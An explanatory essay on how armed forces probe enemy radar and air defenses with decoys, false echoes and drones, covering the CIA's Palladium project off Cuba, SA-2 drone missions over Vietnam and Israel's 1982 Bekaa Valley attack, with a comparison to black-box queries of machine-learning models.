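# Probing Enemy Sensors and Air Defenses with Feints and Decoys

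## What probing a defense means and what it can reveal

Probing an air defense means provoking it to see how it responds. In the simplest case, a cheap drone crosses a border, a radar on the other side switches on to follow it, and a receiver well back from the border records the radar's signal. The drone may be unarmed, and its owner may not expect it back. The owner wants the recording to help plan a later attack with real aircraft or missiles. Armed forces have done this since the early Cold War. Israel's 1982 operation against Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley is the best-known success, and the decoy drones that Russia flies into Ukraine have brought the practice back into the news.

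*Countermeasures*, a chapter of a US Navy textbook, lists what a receiver can pick up from a radar signal: its direction, frequency, pulse length, number of pulses per second and the rate at which the antenna scans. One direction gives only a line on a map, but lines from two or more positions cross at the transmitter. An analyst or a computer then compares the measurements with known signals to identify the type of radar and the weapon it serves. Electronic intelligence, or ELINT, is the US military's name for information from radar and other signals that carry no speech or text.

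*Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), US doctrine published by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defines electromagnetic probing as sending radiation into an adversary's devices to learn what they do and how well they do it. This definition is narrower than the practice, since it covers a false radar echo but not a drone that merely reflects the defender's own beam. Here, a probe is any action taken to make a defense respond in order to observe the response. It may use a decoy, which is an object or signal made to look like a real target, or a feint, which is a real but limited movement or attack meant to draw a reaction. Many decoys are not probes, such as those sent only to make the enemy waste missiles, because the sender does not need to observe the response.

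### From detection to firing

How much a probe reveals depends on how far into the defense it gets. *Systems of Systems* (Mattes, 2019), a US Air Force officer's account of how modern air defenses fit together, divides the work of air defense into air surveillance, battle management and weapons control.

Surveillance begins when a search radar, which finds and follows aircraft over a wide area, detects an echo. The echo could be clutter from the surroundings, but if it persists, the system starts a track, and a person or computer labels it friend, foe or unknown. Correlation then determines whether three tracks close together are three aircraft or one, and the system keeps the track up to date. In battle management, commanders or their software judge whether the track is a threat, decide whether to engage it, choose a type of weapon and confirm the order. The unit that will shoot handles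 weapons control. This is often a surface-to-air missile (SAM) battery, a ground unit with launchers and radars. The battery assigns a missile to the target, finds the target with its fire-control radar (which tracks one object precisely enough to guide a missile), fires, guides the missile to the target and checks the result.

An outsider can detect few of these steps. Search and fire-control radars emit signals, and a launch is hard to hide, but identification and threat evaluation happen inside a computer or a person's head. A drone that the defender dismisses as harmless may therefore expose only a search radar, and a prober who wants to see the fire-control radar has to send something that looks worth shooting at.

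Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With Waveforms and Wits* (1987) quotes a Pentagon briefing that treated the sequence as a chain in which every step must succeed, so an attacker can defeat the intercept by breaking one link. Mattes considers that picture out of date because modern defenses run many such chains in parallel over redundant communications, and losing one node seldom stops the rest. If that is right, probing is also less useful, because what an attacker learns about one battery reveals less about the network behind it. For example, a unit on the US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) depends less on what its own radar can see, according to *Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS)*, an overview from the Washington research institute CSIS. A prober could watch a missile leave one site without learning which radar had found the target.

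IBCS is also a fair example of where software sits in the chain. CSIS expected it to lower the chance that two units fire at the same target, and *Battle management C2 systems are driving the next phase*, from the defense news publisher Shephard Media, reports that it also recommends which weapons to use. Mattes describes the wider trend as a move from people "in the loop", who process the surveillance data themselves, to people "on the loop", who supervise while machines process it. None of this requires AI in the sense of a model trained on data. The manufacturer Israel Aerospace Industries advertises "AI-driven data fusion" in *Sovereign Skies*, meaning software that merges data from many sensors into one picture of the sky, but this is a sales description with little technical detail. A trained model seems to fit most naturally in merging and identifying tracks, followed by threat evaluation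 and weapon choice. An outside observer would struggle to tell a trained model from hand-written rules at any of these steps.

### Facts about equipment and facts about people

Analysts of electronic intelligence (ELINT) have long distinguished technical ELINT from operational ELINT. Bernard (2009), in *Electronic Intelligence (ELINT) at NSA*, a short history from the US National Security Agency, describes technical ELINT as the study of signal structure, the radar's modes of operation and the weapons it works with. Engineers use it to build jammers and warning receivers. Operational ELINT covers where particular radars are and how their owners typically run them, and mission planners use it. The US RB-47 aircraft that probed Soviet defenses during the Cold War served technical as well as operational purposes, since the warning receivers on B-52 bombers drew on ELINT.

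A probe can reveal six things, and they do not all fall neatly on one side of that division.

The signals a defense uses depend mostly on its equipment. A radar's hardware and software determine its frequencies and pulse patterns, which take work to change. But orders determine which modes the crew switches on, so a recording contains only what the defender was willing to transmit that day.

The smallest target a radar can detect at a given distance also depends mainly on the machine. Operators can often change it somewhat by setting how strong an echo must be before the system reports it, but a more sensitive setting causes more false alarms.

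Commanders decide where to place their batteries, and a mobile battery may be gone by morning. Location is probably the easiest thing to learn from a radar that transmits, but it is also one of the quickest to go out of date.

The rules and habits that govern firing are entirely human: who may give permission, whether a crew shoots at unknown tracks, whether it fires one missile or two, and what it does when frightened. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites Colonel Sam Peacock, who had flown with the US crews that hunted SAM batteries in the Vietnam War. He recalled that starting the launch sequence for a radar-seeking missile was often enough to make a battery shut off its radar. An enemy could not have learned this from a technical manual. The article also says Soviet operators had strict orders about when to transmit and faced a firing squad if they shut down without permission, but it suggests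 this discipline would probably not last once missiles had destroyed a few neighboring sites. Crews' behavior can differ from their written rules, and a probe shows that behavior, at least at the level of danger it creates.

Reaction time depends on both equipment and people. An observer can time the interval between a drone's crossing and the first radar signal, or between the signal and a launch. The equipment sets a minimum and the people add to it, but the observer can measure only the total. A slow response might mean an old radar, a cautious commander or a crew away from its post.

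To estimate the last item, the number of missiles left, the prober counts launches and subtracts them from a starting figure, which has to come from another source. Even one unnoticed truck delivery makes the estimate too low.

Defenders can also mislead an enemy who is studying them. American crews listened for a signal that North Vietnamese missile radars gave off just before a launch. The radar operators learned to transmit that signal without launching. They also learned to fire first in the general direction of an aircraft and turn on the tracking radar only at the last moment. The equipment had not changed, and the Americans understood it correctly, but they were wrong about how the operators would use it.

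### Secret designs and visible behavior

Governments try to keep nearly everything in this list secret. The US Department of Defense (2025) manual for officials who decide what to classify includes frequencies, sensitivity, thresholds, reaction time, location and on-hand stockpile among the details that may need protection. The manual covers secrecy in general and does not discuss probing, which makes the overlap more significant.

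Classification forbids the people who hold information to pass it on, and grades the information by the damage its disclosure would do. This works well for designs, source code, training data and the settings of a trained model, which can all stay on guarded computers while the system is used in the field. It protects the system's behavior much less well, because outsiders can observe it. A radar sends energy at objects its owner does not control, and some of that energy reaches anyone who is listening. People without a security clearance can also film a launch.

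The department's own guidance allows for this. Officials must ask whether they can protect a given detail and for how long, and whether they can conceal a weakness or it is "inherent in the system". The Department of Defense's *Handbook for Writing Security Classification Guidance* (1999), an earlier guide to the same task, states more directly that once equipment reaches production or deployment, protecting some information may be neither practical nor possible.

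A defender can hide how its sensors and weapons behave. Emission control means keeping radars and radios silent, or limiting their use, so that the enemy has little to record. A reserve mode is a way of operating a sensor or weapon that its owner saves for war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define such modes as ones that help if the enemy does not know or understand them beforehand, but that the enemy could exploit or neutralize if it did. However, a silent radar detects nothing, and a crew gets less practice with a mode it may not use in the open.

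### When probing resembles querying a model

Computer security researchers make a similar distinction between knowing how a system works inside and being able to watch what it does. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack on a machine-learning system as one by an attacker with full knowledge of it, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals. A gray-box attack falls between the two, as would probing by someone who has captured one battery or read a stolen manual. Query access is the ability to submit inputs to a model and receive its outputs. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, adds that the queries come before the attacker sends the final input. This timing matters for warfare because the attacker still has a chance to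 learn from the queries.

Classification, when it succeeds, denies an enemy white-box access to a defense, but it does not by itself prevent query access. Whether a prober on a battlefield really has query access depends on four conditions.

The prober must choose the input, a condition that someone who only listens to radars operating normally does not meet. A drone's owner can choose its route, height and shape, but has less control over the echo that reaches the radar. According to *Countermeasures*, the reflection from one aircraft or ship can vary a thousandfold with the radar's viewing angle, so two flights that look identical to the sender may look quite different to the defense.

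The prober also needs an observation channel, a way to see how the defense responds. This may be intercepted signals, a camera, or a decoy's failure to return. Suya and colleagues classify attacks by how much information the model returns. Some models return a score for every possible answer, while others return only a single label. An air defense's response is usually closer to a single label, and often reveals even less. Silence may mean that the radar missed the drone, that the crew saw it and ignored it, or that another sensor was tracking it without transmitting.

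A prober may also be limited in how often it can repeat a trial. Suya and colleagues note that fees, query limits and the wish to avoid suspicion can all restrict an online attacker. A military prober uses up drones, warns the enemy and sometimes risks starting a fight. The number of trials it needs depends on how consistent the responses are. Suppose a prober has decoys in sixteen sizes, knows that the largest draws a response and wants to find the smallest that does. If the radar always responds at or above some size and never below it, four flights are enough, because each result halves the remaining possibilities and the prober can use it to choose the next size. Each cycle of probing, reading the result and choosing the next probe is called an adaptive round. If the radar instead responds to a certain size on only half of the passes, three passes in a row will draw no response one time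 in eight, and a prober could wrongly conclude that the radar never responds to that size.

Finally, the system must stay the same between trials, or the results will describe different systems. A computer model with fixed settings meets this condition easily, but an air defense may not, partly because the probe itself can prompt a change. US doctrine uses the term "reprogramming" for deliberately altering sensors, electronic warfare equipment or the tactics for using them in response to changes in the enemy's equipment or tactics. In 1987 American forces still had to send this work back to the United States, and Air & Space Forces Magazine described a program to let commanders do it in the field. The faster a defender can reprogram, the sooner a probe's findings become outdated. Research on black-box attacks offers limited help here, because Suya and colleagues' classification excludes models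 that change during the attack.

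## Measuring Soviet radar with false aircraft and drones, 1960–1966

In 1960 the CIA was building a spy plane called Oxcart to replace the U-2. A Soviet SA-2 missile had shot down a U-2 on May 1 of that year. Oxcart would fly at about 90,000 feet and more than three times the speed of sound. To keep it off Soviet radar screens, its designers gave it sharp edges, tilted its rudders inward and used as much radar-absorbing material as they could. Gene Poteat, a CIA engineer who worked on the project, recalled in his 1999 memoir *Engineering in the CIA* that nobody knew how small its radar echo had to be, because that depended on how good the Soviet radars were. In a second memoir, *Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (2014), he added that President Eisenhower would allow no flights over the Soviet Union unless the CIA could prove that the aircraft was invisible to those radars.

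### What listening could not reveal

The CIA could already intercept radar signals. *ELINT A Scientific System*, an article in the agency's journal, said that by recording and analyzing a radar's pulses "we can learn all about it". Poteat thought much less of the method, since an analyst could estimate a radar's performance from its signal, but not accurately. A receiver also needed a line of sight to the radar, and most Soviet radars were far beyond the horizon. Electronics (1964), a trade magazine, reported that Soviet crews held back their transmissions until the last minute, so an aircraft might have to enter Soviet airspace to pick up a tracking radar or a missile's command signals.

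Engineers detected radars beyond the horizon by picking up their reflected signals. At a site in northern Iran, they pointed antennas at Soviet missiles on test flights and received signals that tracking radars nearly a thousand miles away had bounced off the missiles. To find the Tall King, a large new early-warning radar, they attached receivers to a 60-foot dish in New Jersey, aimed it at the moon and waited for each site's signal to reflect back as the Earth turned. They found a great many sites, which covered almost all of the Soviet Union.

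Aircraft measured how much power the radars sent out and in which directions. *Quality ELINT* (Nance, 1968) describes this program in detail. In 1958 the CIA flew a C-119 through the air corridors to Berlin to measure a radar called Bar Lock. Analysts working mainly from photographs had estimated its power at up to 5 megawatts per transmitter, but the flights indicated somewhat less than 1. From 1963 crews carried much better equipment on flights near Cuba, East Germany, Sakhalin and the Soviet Arctic, and some projects took more than 40 missions. According to Poteat, the measurements showed that Soviet radars covered low altitudes far better than analysts had thought, and the US bomber force changed its war plans to fly lower.

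None of this described the receiver. Anyone within range can measure the energy a radar sends out, but the transmitted signal does not reveal how faint an echo the receiver can pick out from its own electrical noise. *The EWTES (Echo Range) Story* (Williamson, 2000) describes the same gap in a project to build an imitation of the Fan Song E, the fire-control radar of a later SA-2 version. The engineers could not determine from recordings how noisy the receiver was or what protection against jamming it contained, so an experienced colleague deduced the missing details. His deductions proved quite accurate once intelligence agencies had examined the real equipment, but this method could not establish how often a Soviet operator would overlook a faint blip.

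### Sending a radar's own pulse back to it

To learn what a radar operator has seen, the prober needs to show him something and find out whether he reports it. The CIA once did this with a real aircraft to test whether the Soviet Tall King radar could measure height. An RB-47 over the Sea of Japan dropped 5,000 feet and quickly climbed back. A nearby National Security Agency (NSA) site that intercepted foreign communications confirmed that the Soviets had reported the change in altitude.

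Project Palladium made false aircraft appear on Soviet radar. Its equipment received a radar's pulse, held it in a variable delay line and transmitted it back. A radar works out distance from the time a pulse takes to return, so each extra microsecond of delay makes the target appear about 150 meters farther away. The operator could make the false aircraft approach at a chosen speed by shortening the delay smoothly, and could set its apparent size by adjusting the strength of the returned pulse. Price (1985), in *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*, covers earlier uses of false echoes in the Second World War, such as Moonshine, which supported American bombers over Europe in 1942. Those echoes were meant to mislead the Germans, whereas Palladium's crews wanted to find the point at which the Soviets no longer noticed the false aircraft.

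Engineers express a target's size on radar as its radar cross-section, σ, which is roughly the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same echo. A pulse spreads out on its way to the target, so its energy per square meter falls with the square of the distance, R. The target scatters an amount proportional to σ, and this energy spreads out again on the way back, which brings in a second factor of R². The power that reaches the receiver is therefore

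P(received) = P × G² × λ² × σ / ((4π)³ × R⁴)

where P is the transmitted power, λ is the wavelength and G is the antenna's gain, meaning how strongly it concentrates energy in one direction.

If the receiver needs some minimum power to detect an echo, its maximum range grows only with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, σ. Making an aircraft's cross-section 16 times smaller halves that range. Cutting the range to a tenth requires a cross-section 10,000 times smaller, which is why stealth is so hard. Range also grows with the fourth root of the radar's power, so errors in estimating power have a reduced effect. Assuming that Bar Lock transmitted 5 megawatts instead of 1 would overstate its range by only about half.

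Palladium's false echo traveled only one way, from the transmitter to the radar, so it weakened less with distance than a real echo would. The team therefore had to calculate the strength of the echo that an aircraft with the chosen cross-section would have returned from the chosen position. Poteat says they used the airborne measurements of power and beam coverage to do this. They could then imitate anything from a nearly invisible aircraft to a very large one, at any speed, at any altitude and along any path.

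They still needed a way to tell whether the Soviets were tracking the false aircraft. After considering several Soviet reactions that might reveal this, they found that they could hear it in real time by monitoring certain communications links. Each operation therefore had a CIA team to run the equipment, an NSA team to listen and a military team in support. The smallest blip that the Soviets noticed measured the sensitivity of the radar and its operators together.

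### The operation off Havana

Poteat's fullest example comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviets had brought SA-2 batteries to Cuba, and the CIA wanted to know the smallest target that the missile's radar could detect and track. The team installed Palladium on a US Navy destroyer out of Key West. The ship lay off the coast near Havana with only the Palladium antenna just above the Soviet radars' horizon. On Soviet screens, a US fighter would appear to be coming from Key West to fly over Cuba. A submarine that had slipped into Havana Bay was to surface just long enough to release balloons carrying metal spheres of different sizes, which would rise into the false aircraft's path.

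The team used the false aircraft as bait, expecting the early-warning crews to track and report it and the missile crews to switch on the SA-2's radar in preparation for firing. Once that radar was on and pointing the right way, its operators should also see and report the spheres. Russian and Spanish linguists aboard the destroyer would listen for those reports, and the smallest sphere reported would correspond to the smallest aircraft the operators could track. Timing was difficult, partly because a repeater like Palladium puts its echo on the line from the radar through its own antenna. The destroyer, the submarine and the false aircraft all had to stay lined up between Havana and Key West.

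Metal spheres make good test objects because, unlike aircraft, they look the same to radar from every side. A sphere much wider than the radar's wavelength has a cross-section equal to the area of its circular outline. The team also did not need to know the radar's power to interpret the result, because a sphere returns a real echo, and an aircraft with the same cross-section in the same place would have been just as visible.

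Cuban fighters had fired on a Liberian-registered freighter the day before, and the team expected no more restraint toward an American ship. During the operation, fighters took off to intercept the false aircraft, and the Palladium operator kept it just ahead of them. The NSA team heard a Cuban pilot radio that he had the intruder in sight and was about to make a firing pass. Poteat nodded to the engineer, who switched off the false aircraft. The pilot had reported seeing an aircraft that did not exist, which suggests some caution about treating intercepted reports as a record of what people saw.

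Poteat says the team got its answers but does not give the size of the smallest sphere the operators reported. The team concluded that Soviet radars would detect and track Oxcart as soon as it came over the horizon, which by then surprised none of them. The aircraft would have to rely on its speed and altitude, and eventually on jammers.

The measurements were more useful for later designs, because a detection threshold gives designers a number to aim for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crew can just track a sphere with a cross-section of 0.1 square meters at 40 kilometers. To come within 10 kilometers unseen, a quarter of that distance, an aircraft would need a cross-section 256 times smaller, or about 4 square centimeters. Poteat writes that his group set realistic goals of this kind and that the F-117 fighter and B-2 bomber eventually met them. To build such an aircraft, Lockheed's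 designers also needed a way to calculate the cross-section of a complicated shape, and another CIA engineer passed them a formula from Russian work.

### How many trials it takes to find a threshold

As Poteat describes the plan, the submarine would release its spheres in a single timed series. This made sense because each extra visit to Havana Bay risked losing the submarine, but it meant carrying every size, including many that would reveal little. If trials are easy to repeat, as they were when Palladium's operator only had to change the strength of a blip, the prober can choose each size based on the last result.

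Sixteen sizes are numbered from 1, the smallest, to 16, which the radar is known to detect. If the smallest detectable size is 11, the prober tries 8 and hears no report, tries 12 and hears one, tries 10 and hears none, and tries 11 and hears one. Each trial halves the remaining possibilities, so ten trials would find the smallest detectable size among about a thousand, as long as every answer is correct.

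Now suppose the operator misses three in ten visible blips at random but never reports one that is not there. A report still proves that he can see that size, but silence may only mean that he missed the blip. A single run of four trials finds the right size only about 52% of the time, averaged over the sixteen possible answers. If the prober repeats any trial that gets no report, and rules out a size only after three failures in a row, the success rate rises to about 95%, but the average number of trials increases from four to about nine.

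The remaining mistakes all make the defense seem less sensitive than it is, so a planner might send an aircraft that an alert crew would see. An operator might have overlooked a blip, though off Havana this danger was probably small, because missile crews were presumably about as attentive in the middle of the crisis as they would ever be. An operator might also have seen a sphere and not reported it, or reported it over a link that the linguists were not monitoring.

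### What other records confirm

Most of this account depends on Poteat, who took part in the work and wrote about it decades later. Nance, writing in 1968, confirms the airborne measurements of power and beam shape and lists, under Cuba and East Germany, flights in 1963 against the SA-2's Fan Song radar. He does not mention Palladium, but his subject was narrower and he may have had no reason to.

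Poteat describes the precise measurements as completed in preparation for Palladium, but Nance dates the first successful ones against the Fan Song to the summer of 1963, months after the missile crisis. The Havana team may have used cruder figures, or the memoirs may simplify the order of events. The discrepancy matters less for the spheres than for the false aircraft, because a sphere's echo requires no calculation from those measurements.

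*Archangel*, Robarge's official CIA history of Oxcart, supports the conclusion about the aircraft. By early 1964, one argument for revealing Oxcart's existence was that the Tall King radar would be able to identify and track it despite its small echo. Isegoria's *The CIA learned what the Soviets could and could not see on their radars* reprints a later popular account of Palladium, but that account quotes Poteat and so adds little independent support. Poteat's word seems to be the only public evidence for the submarine, the spheres and the vanishing fighter.

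### Drones for the SA-2 to destroy

Palladium could induce a battery to switch on its radar, but it could not show what happened in the last moments of a missile's flight. *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, Nalty's official US Air Force history from 1977, explains how the SA-2 worked. The Fan Song radar tracked both the target and the missile, which carried a radio beacon. A computer on the ground steered the missile by radio, starting no later than four seconds after launch. About 23 seconds after launch, when the missile was about 1,000 feet from the calculated meeting point, the ground station sent a command that armed the warhead. A proximity fuze, in effect a tiny radar on the missile, then detonated it near the target. At the missile's top speed of almost Mach 4, those last 1,000 feet took well under a second.

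Countermeasure designers most wanted the signals from a missile's fuze and beacon. Soohoo explains in *An Elint Vigil, Unmanned*, another article from the CIA's journal, that engineers who know how the fuze works can make the warhead explode at a harmless distance. By jamming the beacon, they can make the ground computer lose track of the missile and misdirect it. Both signals were hard to intercept in peacetime, when crews rarely fired. Soohoo describes an automatic receiver that monitored around the clock for faint leakage from maintenance tests. Crews tested each missile about every six months, and the signal might last only a few seconds. Giving a battery a target to fire at was a quicker way to collect the signals.

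The CIA wanted a drone that would relay the signals from an SA-2 missile attack to a ship or aircraft at a safe distance until the missile destroyed it, according to *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010), a history of American military drones. Ryan Aeronautical built such a drone, the 147D, and had it ready for use over Cuba by December 1962. Just then the Soviets stopped firing SA-2s from the island, and the Air Force had the drones converted for ordinary reconnaissance.

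The United States also sent related drones to Asia. On November 15, 1964, China shot one down during a flight intended to exercise Chinese defenses and reveal how they intercepted aircraft. The loss reached the front page of the New York Times but caused little controversy, whereas the Soviet capture of a U-2 pilot four years earlier had wrecked a summit meeting. Because a drone had no pilot to capture, the United States could provoke a defense much more openly.

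The SA-2 became an urgent problem on July 24, 1965, when one destroyed an American F-4C fighter west of Hanoi and damaged three others. The Air Force sent another version of the drone, the 147E, over North Vietnam to collect the missile's signals. The first mission drew no fire. Trench Art's *To Save Crews from Deadly Missiles Over Vietnam, The U.S. Air Force Sent Drones On Daring Suicide Missions* quotes Dale Weaver, a Ryan contractor, as saying that nobody had enlarged the drone's radar echo, so it did not look worth firing at. The drone landed safely by parachute, but the Americans had learned little about the SA-2's fuze.

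The Air Force lost one drone on October 20 and another on November 6. Both captured some signals from SA-2 batteries, but not the fuze signal. Ryan's drone manager found that the electronics were overheating, and the one remaining 147E went back to the United States for maintenance and upgrades. On February 13, 1966, it flew into North Vietnam carrying a reflector that made it easy to see on radar. A battery fired, and the drone relayed the fuze signal to a crewed American aircraft, according to The National Interest's *In 1966, U.S. Air Force Drones Tricked North Vietnamese Missileers Into Giving Up Their Secrets*.

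The National Interest reports that the Navy used the data, but the flights are hard to connect to a particular device. Nalty describes warning receivers in American combat aircraft that could detect the guidance signal and alert the pilot to a missile in the air. The pilot could then dive or climb in a turn too sharp for the missile to follow. Williamson describes Navy tests that led to a combination of jammers, steep dives and chaff (strips of material that reflect radar). Neither writer credits the drones with contributing to these defenses. Nalty's history leaves out closely held intelligence, as its foreword explains, so evidence of a connection may be in files he did not use. It is also unclear whether anyone built a jammer for the fuze.

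The guidance signal was the hardest for the North Vietnamese to hide of all the signals that warned pilots. In 1965 Fan Song crews doubled their radar's pulse rate 30 to 40 seconds before a launch, and American receivers could detect this too. Crews later learned to keep the radar ready but silent while other radars tracked the target, then start transmitting at the higher rate, so there was no doubling to detect. They could not drop the guidance signal, because the missile needed it to reach the target. After 1968, when some crews could track aircraft through an optical sight, they still had to steer the missile by radio.

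## Israel's drones and decoys over the Bekaa Valley, 1973–1982

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise, and Israeli pilots met denser air defenses than the Americans had faced over North Vietnam. *The Bekaa Valley War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002), which draws on an interview with David Ivry, the Israeli Air Force's second in command in 1973, reports that Egypt had 70 SA-2s, 65 SA-3s and 20 of the newer, mobile SA-6s, and that Syria had another 34 missile batteries. Israel lost 50 aircraft in the first three days, in about 1,220 sorties (flights by a single aircraft). At that loss rate of about 4%, an aircraft has only about an even chance of surviving 17 sorties.

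Israel won the war, but Ezer Weizman, a former head of the air force, said that the missile had "bent the wing of the fighter plane". Other Western air forces also feared that aircraft could no longer defeat such a network. The war was not quite a fair test of that belief. Ivry recalled in *The Air Arm during the Lebanon War 1982*, a chapter of the Italian Ministry of Defence's *Airpower in 20th Century*, that the air force had asked for 48 hours to attack missile sites and air bases before doing anything else. Instead it had to help stop the ground invasions from the first day, so nobody found out whether its plan would have worked.

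Officers who rebuilt the force afterward blamed much of the problem on stale information. Amos Amir, then head of operations, remembered that the Egyptians moved their batteries constantly, so pilots reached the reported coordinates and found nothing there. According to Milstein's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* (2016), Amir wanted a command center where a computer would collect every report of a battery's position in real time, instead of ten hours late. Eliahu Yitzhaki, who later commanded the electronic warfare division, gave more weight to jamming. He told Milstein that missiles hit all four aircraft in one raid late in the war, but that every aircraft escaped damage in a later raid that planners coordinated closely with the electronic warfare division.

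Oded Erez, who managed the Israeli air force's first drone program, writes in the Italian Ministry of Defence volume that the air force ordered 25 reconnaissance drones from Teledyne Ryan, whose drones had drawn SA-2 fire over North Vietnam. In 1972 it added a few small Northrop target drones as decoys. The squadron lost most of its drones in 1973, many of them on what Erez calls "suicide missions" against missile batteries. He does not say whether anyone recorded how the batteries responded, so the drones may have served only as decoys and not as probes. After the war the squadron put cameras in Northrop drones and lost none of them to guns or missiles, because they were small and flew fast and low. By 1982 Israel had separate drones for watching batteries and for drawing their fire.

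### Fourteen months of watching

In April 1981 Israeli aircraft shot down two Syrian helicopters over Lebanon, and Syria moved SA-6 missile batteries into the Bekaa Valley. Syria had planned the deployment in advance, according to the CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984), a secret memorandum by several American intelligence agencies. Israel had warned Syria not to put such missiles there. Ivry, by then head of the air force, thought the move crossed a red line, but Israel was about to complete its withdrawal from Egypt's Sinai and was preparing to bomb an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Israel left the batteries alone for fourteen months, which gave it time to study them.

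*The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988), a case study for the US Air Force's staff college, describes the two small drones that did much of this work. The Mastiff carried a stabilized television camera and a panoramic camera, and the Scout carried receivers for radar signals. Both sent what they collected to command posts on the ground and in the air.

Clary blames the Syrians for two mistakes. The SA-6 is a mobile system, but they dug their batteries in and left them there for over a year, so old photographs were still a good guide to where to aim. Crews also switched on their radars frequently, and often used more of them than they needed when practicing engagements. This let the Israelis identify the exact frequencies, which they needed for jamming and for anti-radar missiles (missiles that home in on a radar's signal). The CIA's *Probable Syrian Counter-Antiradiation Missile Tactics Syria-Lebanon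 Border SAM Site S25* (1982), written by photo analysts six weeks after the attack, supports his account of the second mistake. Israel had been able to "fingerprint" each Syrian missile radar, which made its anti-radar missiles more effective.

It is less clear whether the drones provoked these signals or only picked them up. Weapons and Warfare, an anonymous website and a fairly weak source, describes flights meant to trigger the Syrian radars. Air & Space Forces Magazine also cites accounts in which drones "tested out" the batteries' radar and radio frequencies. Clary attributes the recordings to careless Syrian practice and thinks the slow drones attracted little interest by June 1982. If he is right, the Syrians would have transmitted anyway, and much of this was listening rather than probing. Israel also had intelligence from other operations. The magazine cites the journalist Seymour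 Hersh, who wrote that clandestine operations in May 1982 produced extensive data on frequencies and radar coverage.

Israeli aircrews spent months practicing against dummy missile sites in the Negev desert. The army held exercises near the Lebanese border that doubled as rehearsals for an invasion. Clary writes that Syrian and Palestinian forces reacted to the first five exercises, fearing a real attack, and then largely stopped reacting. On the ninth occasion, Israel invaded. As feints, the early exercises presumably showed Israel how its enemies mobilized, and repeating them made a surprise attack easier.

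### Five batteries that arrived late

Israel invaded Lebanon on June 6, 1982, to attack the Palestine Liberation Organization. Its ground commanders soon wanted the air force to destroy the Syrian batteries. Ivry asked for another 24 hours because he had learned that the Syrians were about to change their defenses. The Syrians then moved SA-6 units from the Golan Heights into Lebanon. The original plan covered 14 sites, but Israeli drones spotted five more batteries on the move, and Ivry revised the plan on the morning of June 9.

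These five batteries made up about a quarter of the final 19, and no photograph from the previous months could have shown them in their new positions. They complicate the usual explanation that the Syrians lost because their missiles had not moved for a year. If Israel had followed its old plan, the five would have been free to fire at aircraft bombing the others. Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that knowing the location of every battery that morning was a condition for attacking. To meet it, he kept at least two drones in the air at all times.

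He also took the move as a sign that Syria did not expect a major war, because a government that did would not have weakened the defenses on the road to Damascus. He therefore thought Israel could destroy the batteries without starting a major war.

### The attack on June 9

The attack began at 2 p.m. Syria ordered its fighters to land, and Ivry writes that within five minutes it had no aircraft in the air. He believed the Syrians wanted their missile crews to be able to fire at anything without identifying it first. Landing the fighters protected Syrian pilots from their own missiles, but it also removed a check that might have led someone to question whether the targets were real.

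Clary gives the most detailed account of what happened next, relying heavily on *Moscow's Lessons from the 1982 Lebanon Air War*, a 1984 RAND report by Benjamin Lambeth. In Clary's account, surveillance drones, probably Mastiffs and Scouts, went in first to check the batteries' positions and frequencies. A large force of decoys followed, some launched from aircraft and others from the ground. On radar, they had roughly the speed and appearance of attacking aircraft. They approached with the afternoon sun behind them, which made it hard for the Syrians to use their optical sights and pushed them toward radar.

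The crews switched on their fire-control radars and launched most of their available missiles at the decoys. An Israeli Boeing 707 full of receivers was monitoring the radar signals. When its operators confirmed that the radars were fully active and the batteries were reloading for the first time, the Israeli commander began the real attack.

The 707 started jamming only then, along with helicopters, ground stations and the attacking aircraft. Ivry explained in his interview that jamming helps your own fighters, but you cannot jam while you want to listen. Jamming from the start could have hidden the decoys from the Syrians and drowned out the signals Israel was waiting for.

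Artillery crews shelled the batteries, correcting their aim with television pictures from the Mastiffs, and rockets spread chaff. F-4 fighters fired anti-radar missiles. The commander then used the drones' pictures and the 707's receivers to work out which sites could still fight. An E-2C, a radar surveillance plane, guided more aircraft toward them through gaps in the defenses. The Syrians kept launching missiles from sites that had lost their radars. They also lit fires to hide the launchers behind smoke, but they did so too late, and the smoke marked their positions for Israeli pilots. Finally they switched off their remaining radars.

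Milstein's interviews suggest that the main weapon was the camera-guided bomb rather than the anti-radar missile. Avi Barber, who led an F-4 squadron, recalled releasing one of these bombs near the limit of its range, about 32 kilometers from an SA-6 battery. His navigator used the bomb's camera to steer it to the target. The plan allotted four such bombs to each battery. Unlike an anti-radar missile, a camera-guided bomb can be steered into a radar that isn't transmitting. If these bombs did most of the damage, it mattered less that the decoys had made the Syrians switch on their radars, although the decoys would still have used up missiles that could have hit aircraft.

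By that morning Israel already knew the radars' frequencies, the crews' habits and the position of every battery. In the last minutes before the attack, the decoys revealed that the fire-control radars were on and the launchers needed reloading. Earlier surveillance could not have supplied this information, because it would be true only briefly. Israel used it only to decide when to begin. It adapted at most once that day, and the public accounts do not describe it studying the response to one wave of decoys in order to design the next.

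There is also less evidence for the decoys than their reputation suggests. Clary used only public sources and noted that Israel had not declassified the operation, and Milstein wrote in 2016 that the details were still secret. Ivry's chapter does not mention decoys. He thought the E-2C, which was designed to work over the sea, had performed poorly over land, but he admits that Israel publicized its supposed success as a cover story for "other air activity", which he does not explain. That activity could have been the decoys, but it could equally have been something nobody has yet described.

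### Batteries, aircraft and missiles counted

| Source | Missile batteries destroyed | Syrian aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Ivry | 13 confirmed and 6 "paralyzed" on June 9 | 26 in 40 minutes |
| Clary | 17 of 19 in ten minutes | 23 in the first air battle, 85 by the end of the operation |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | All 19 within two hours | 82 by the ceasefire on June 11 |
| Milstein | 15 of 19 in 110 minutes, the rest over the next two days | 90 on June 9, 97 over three days |

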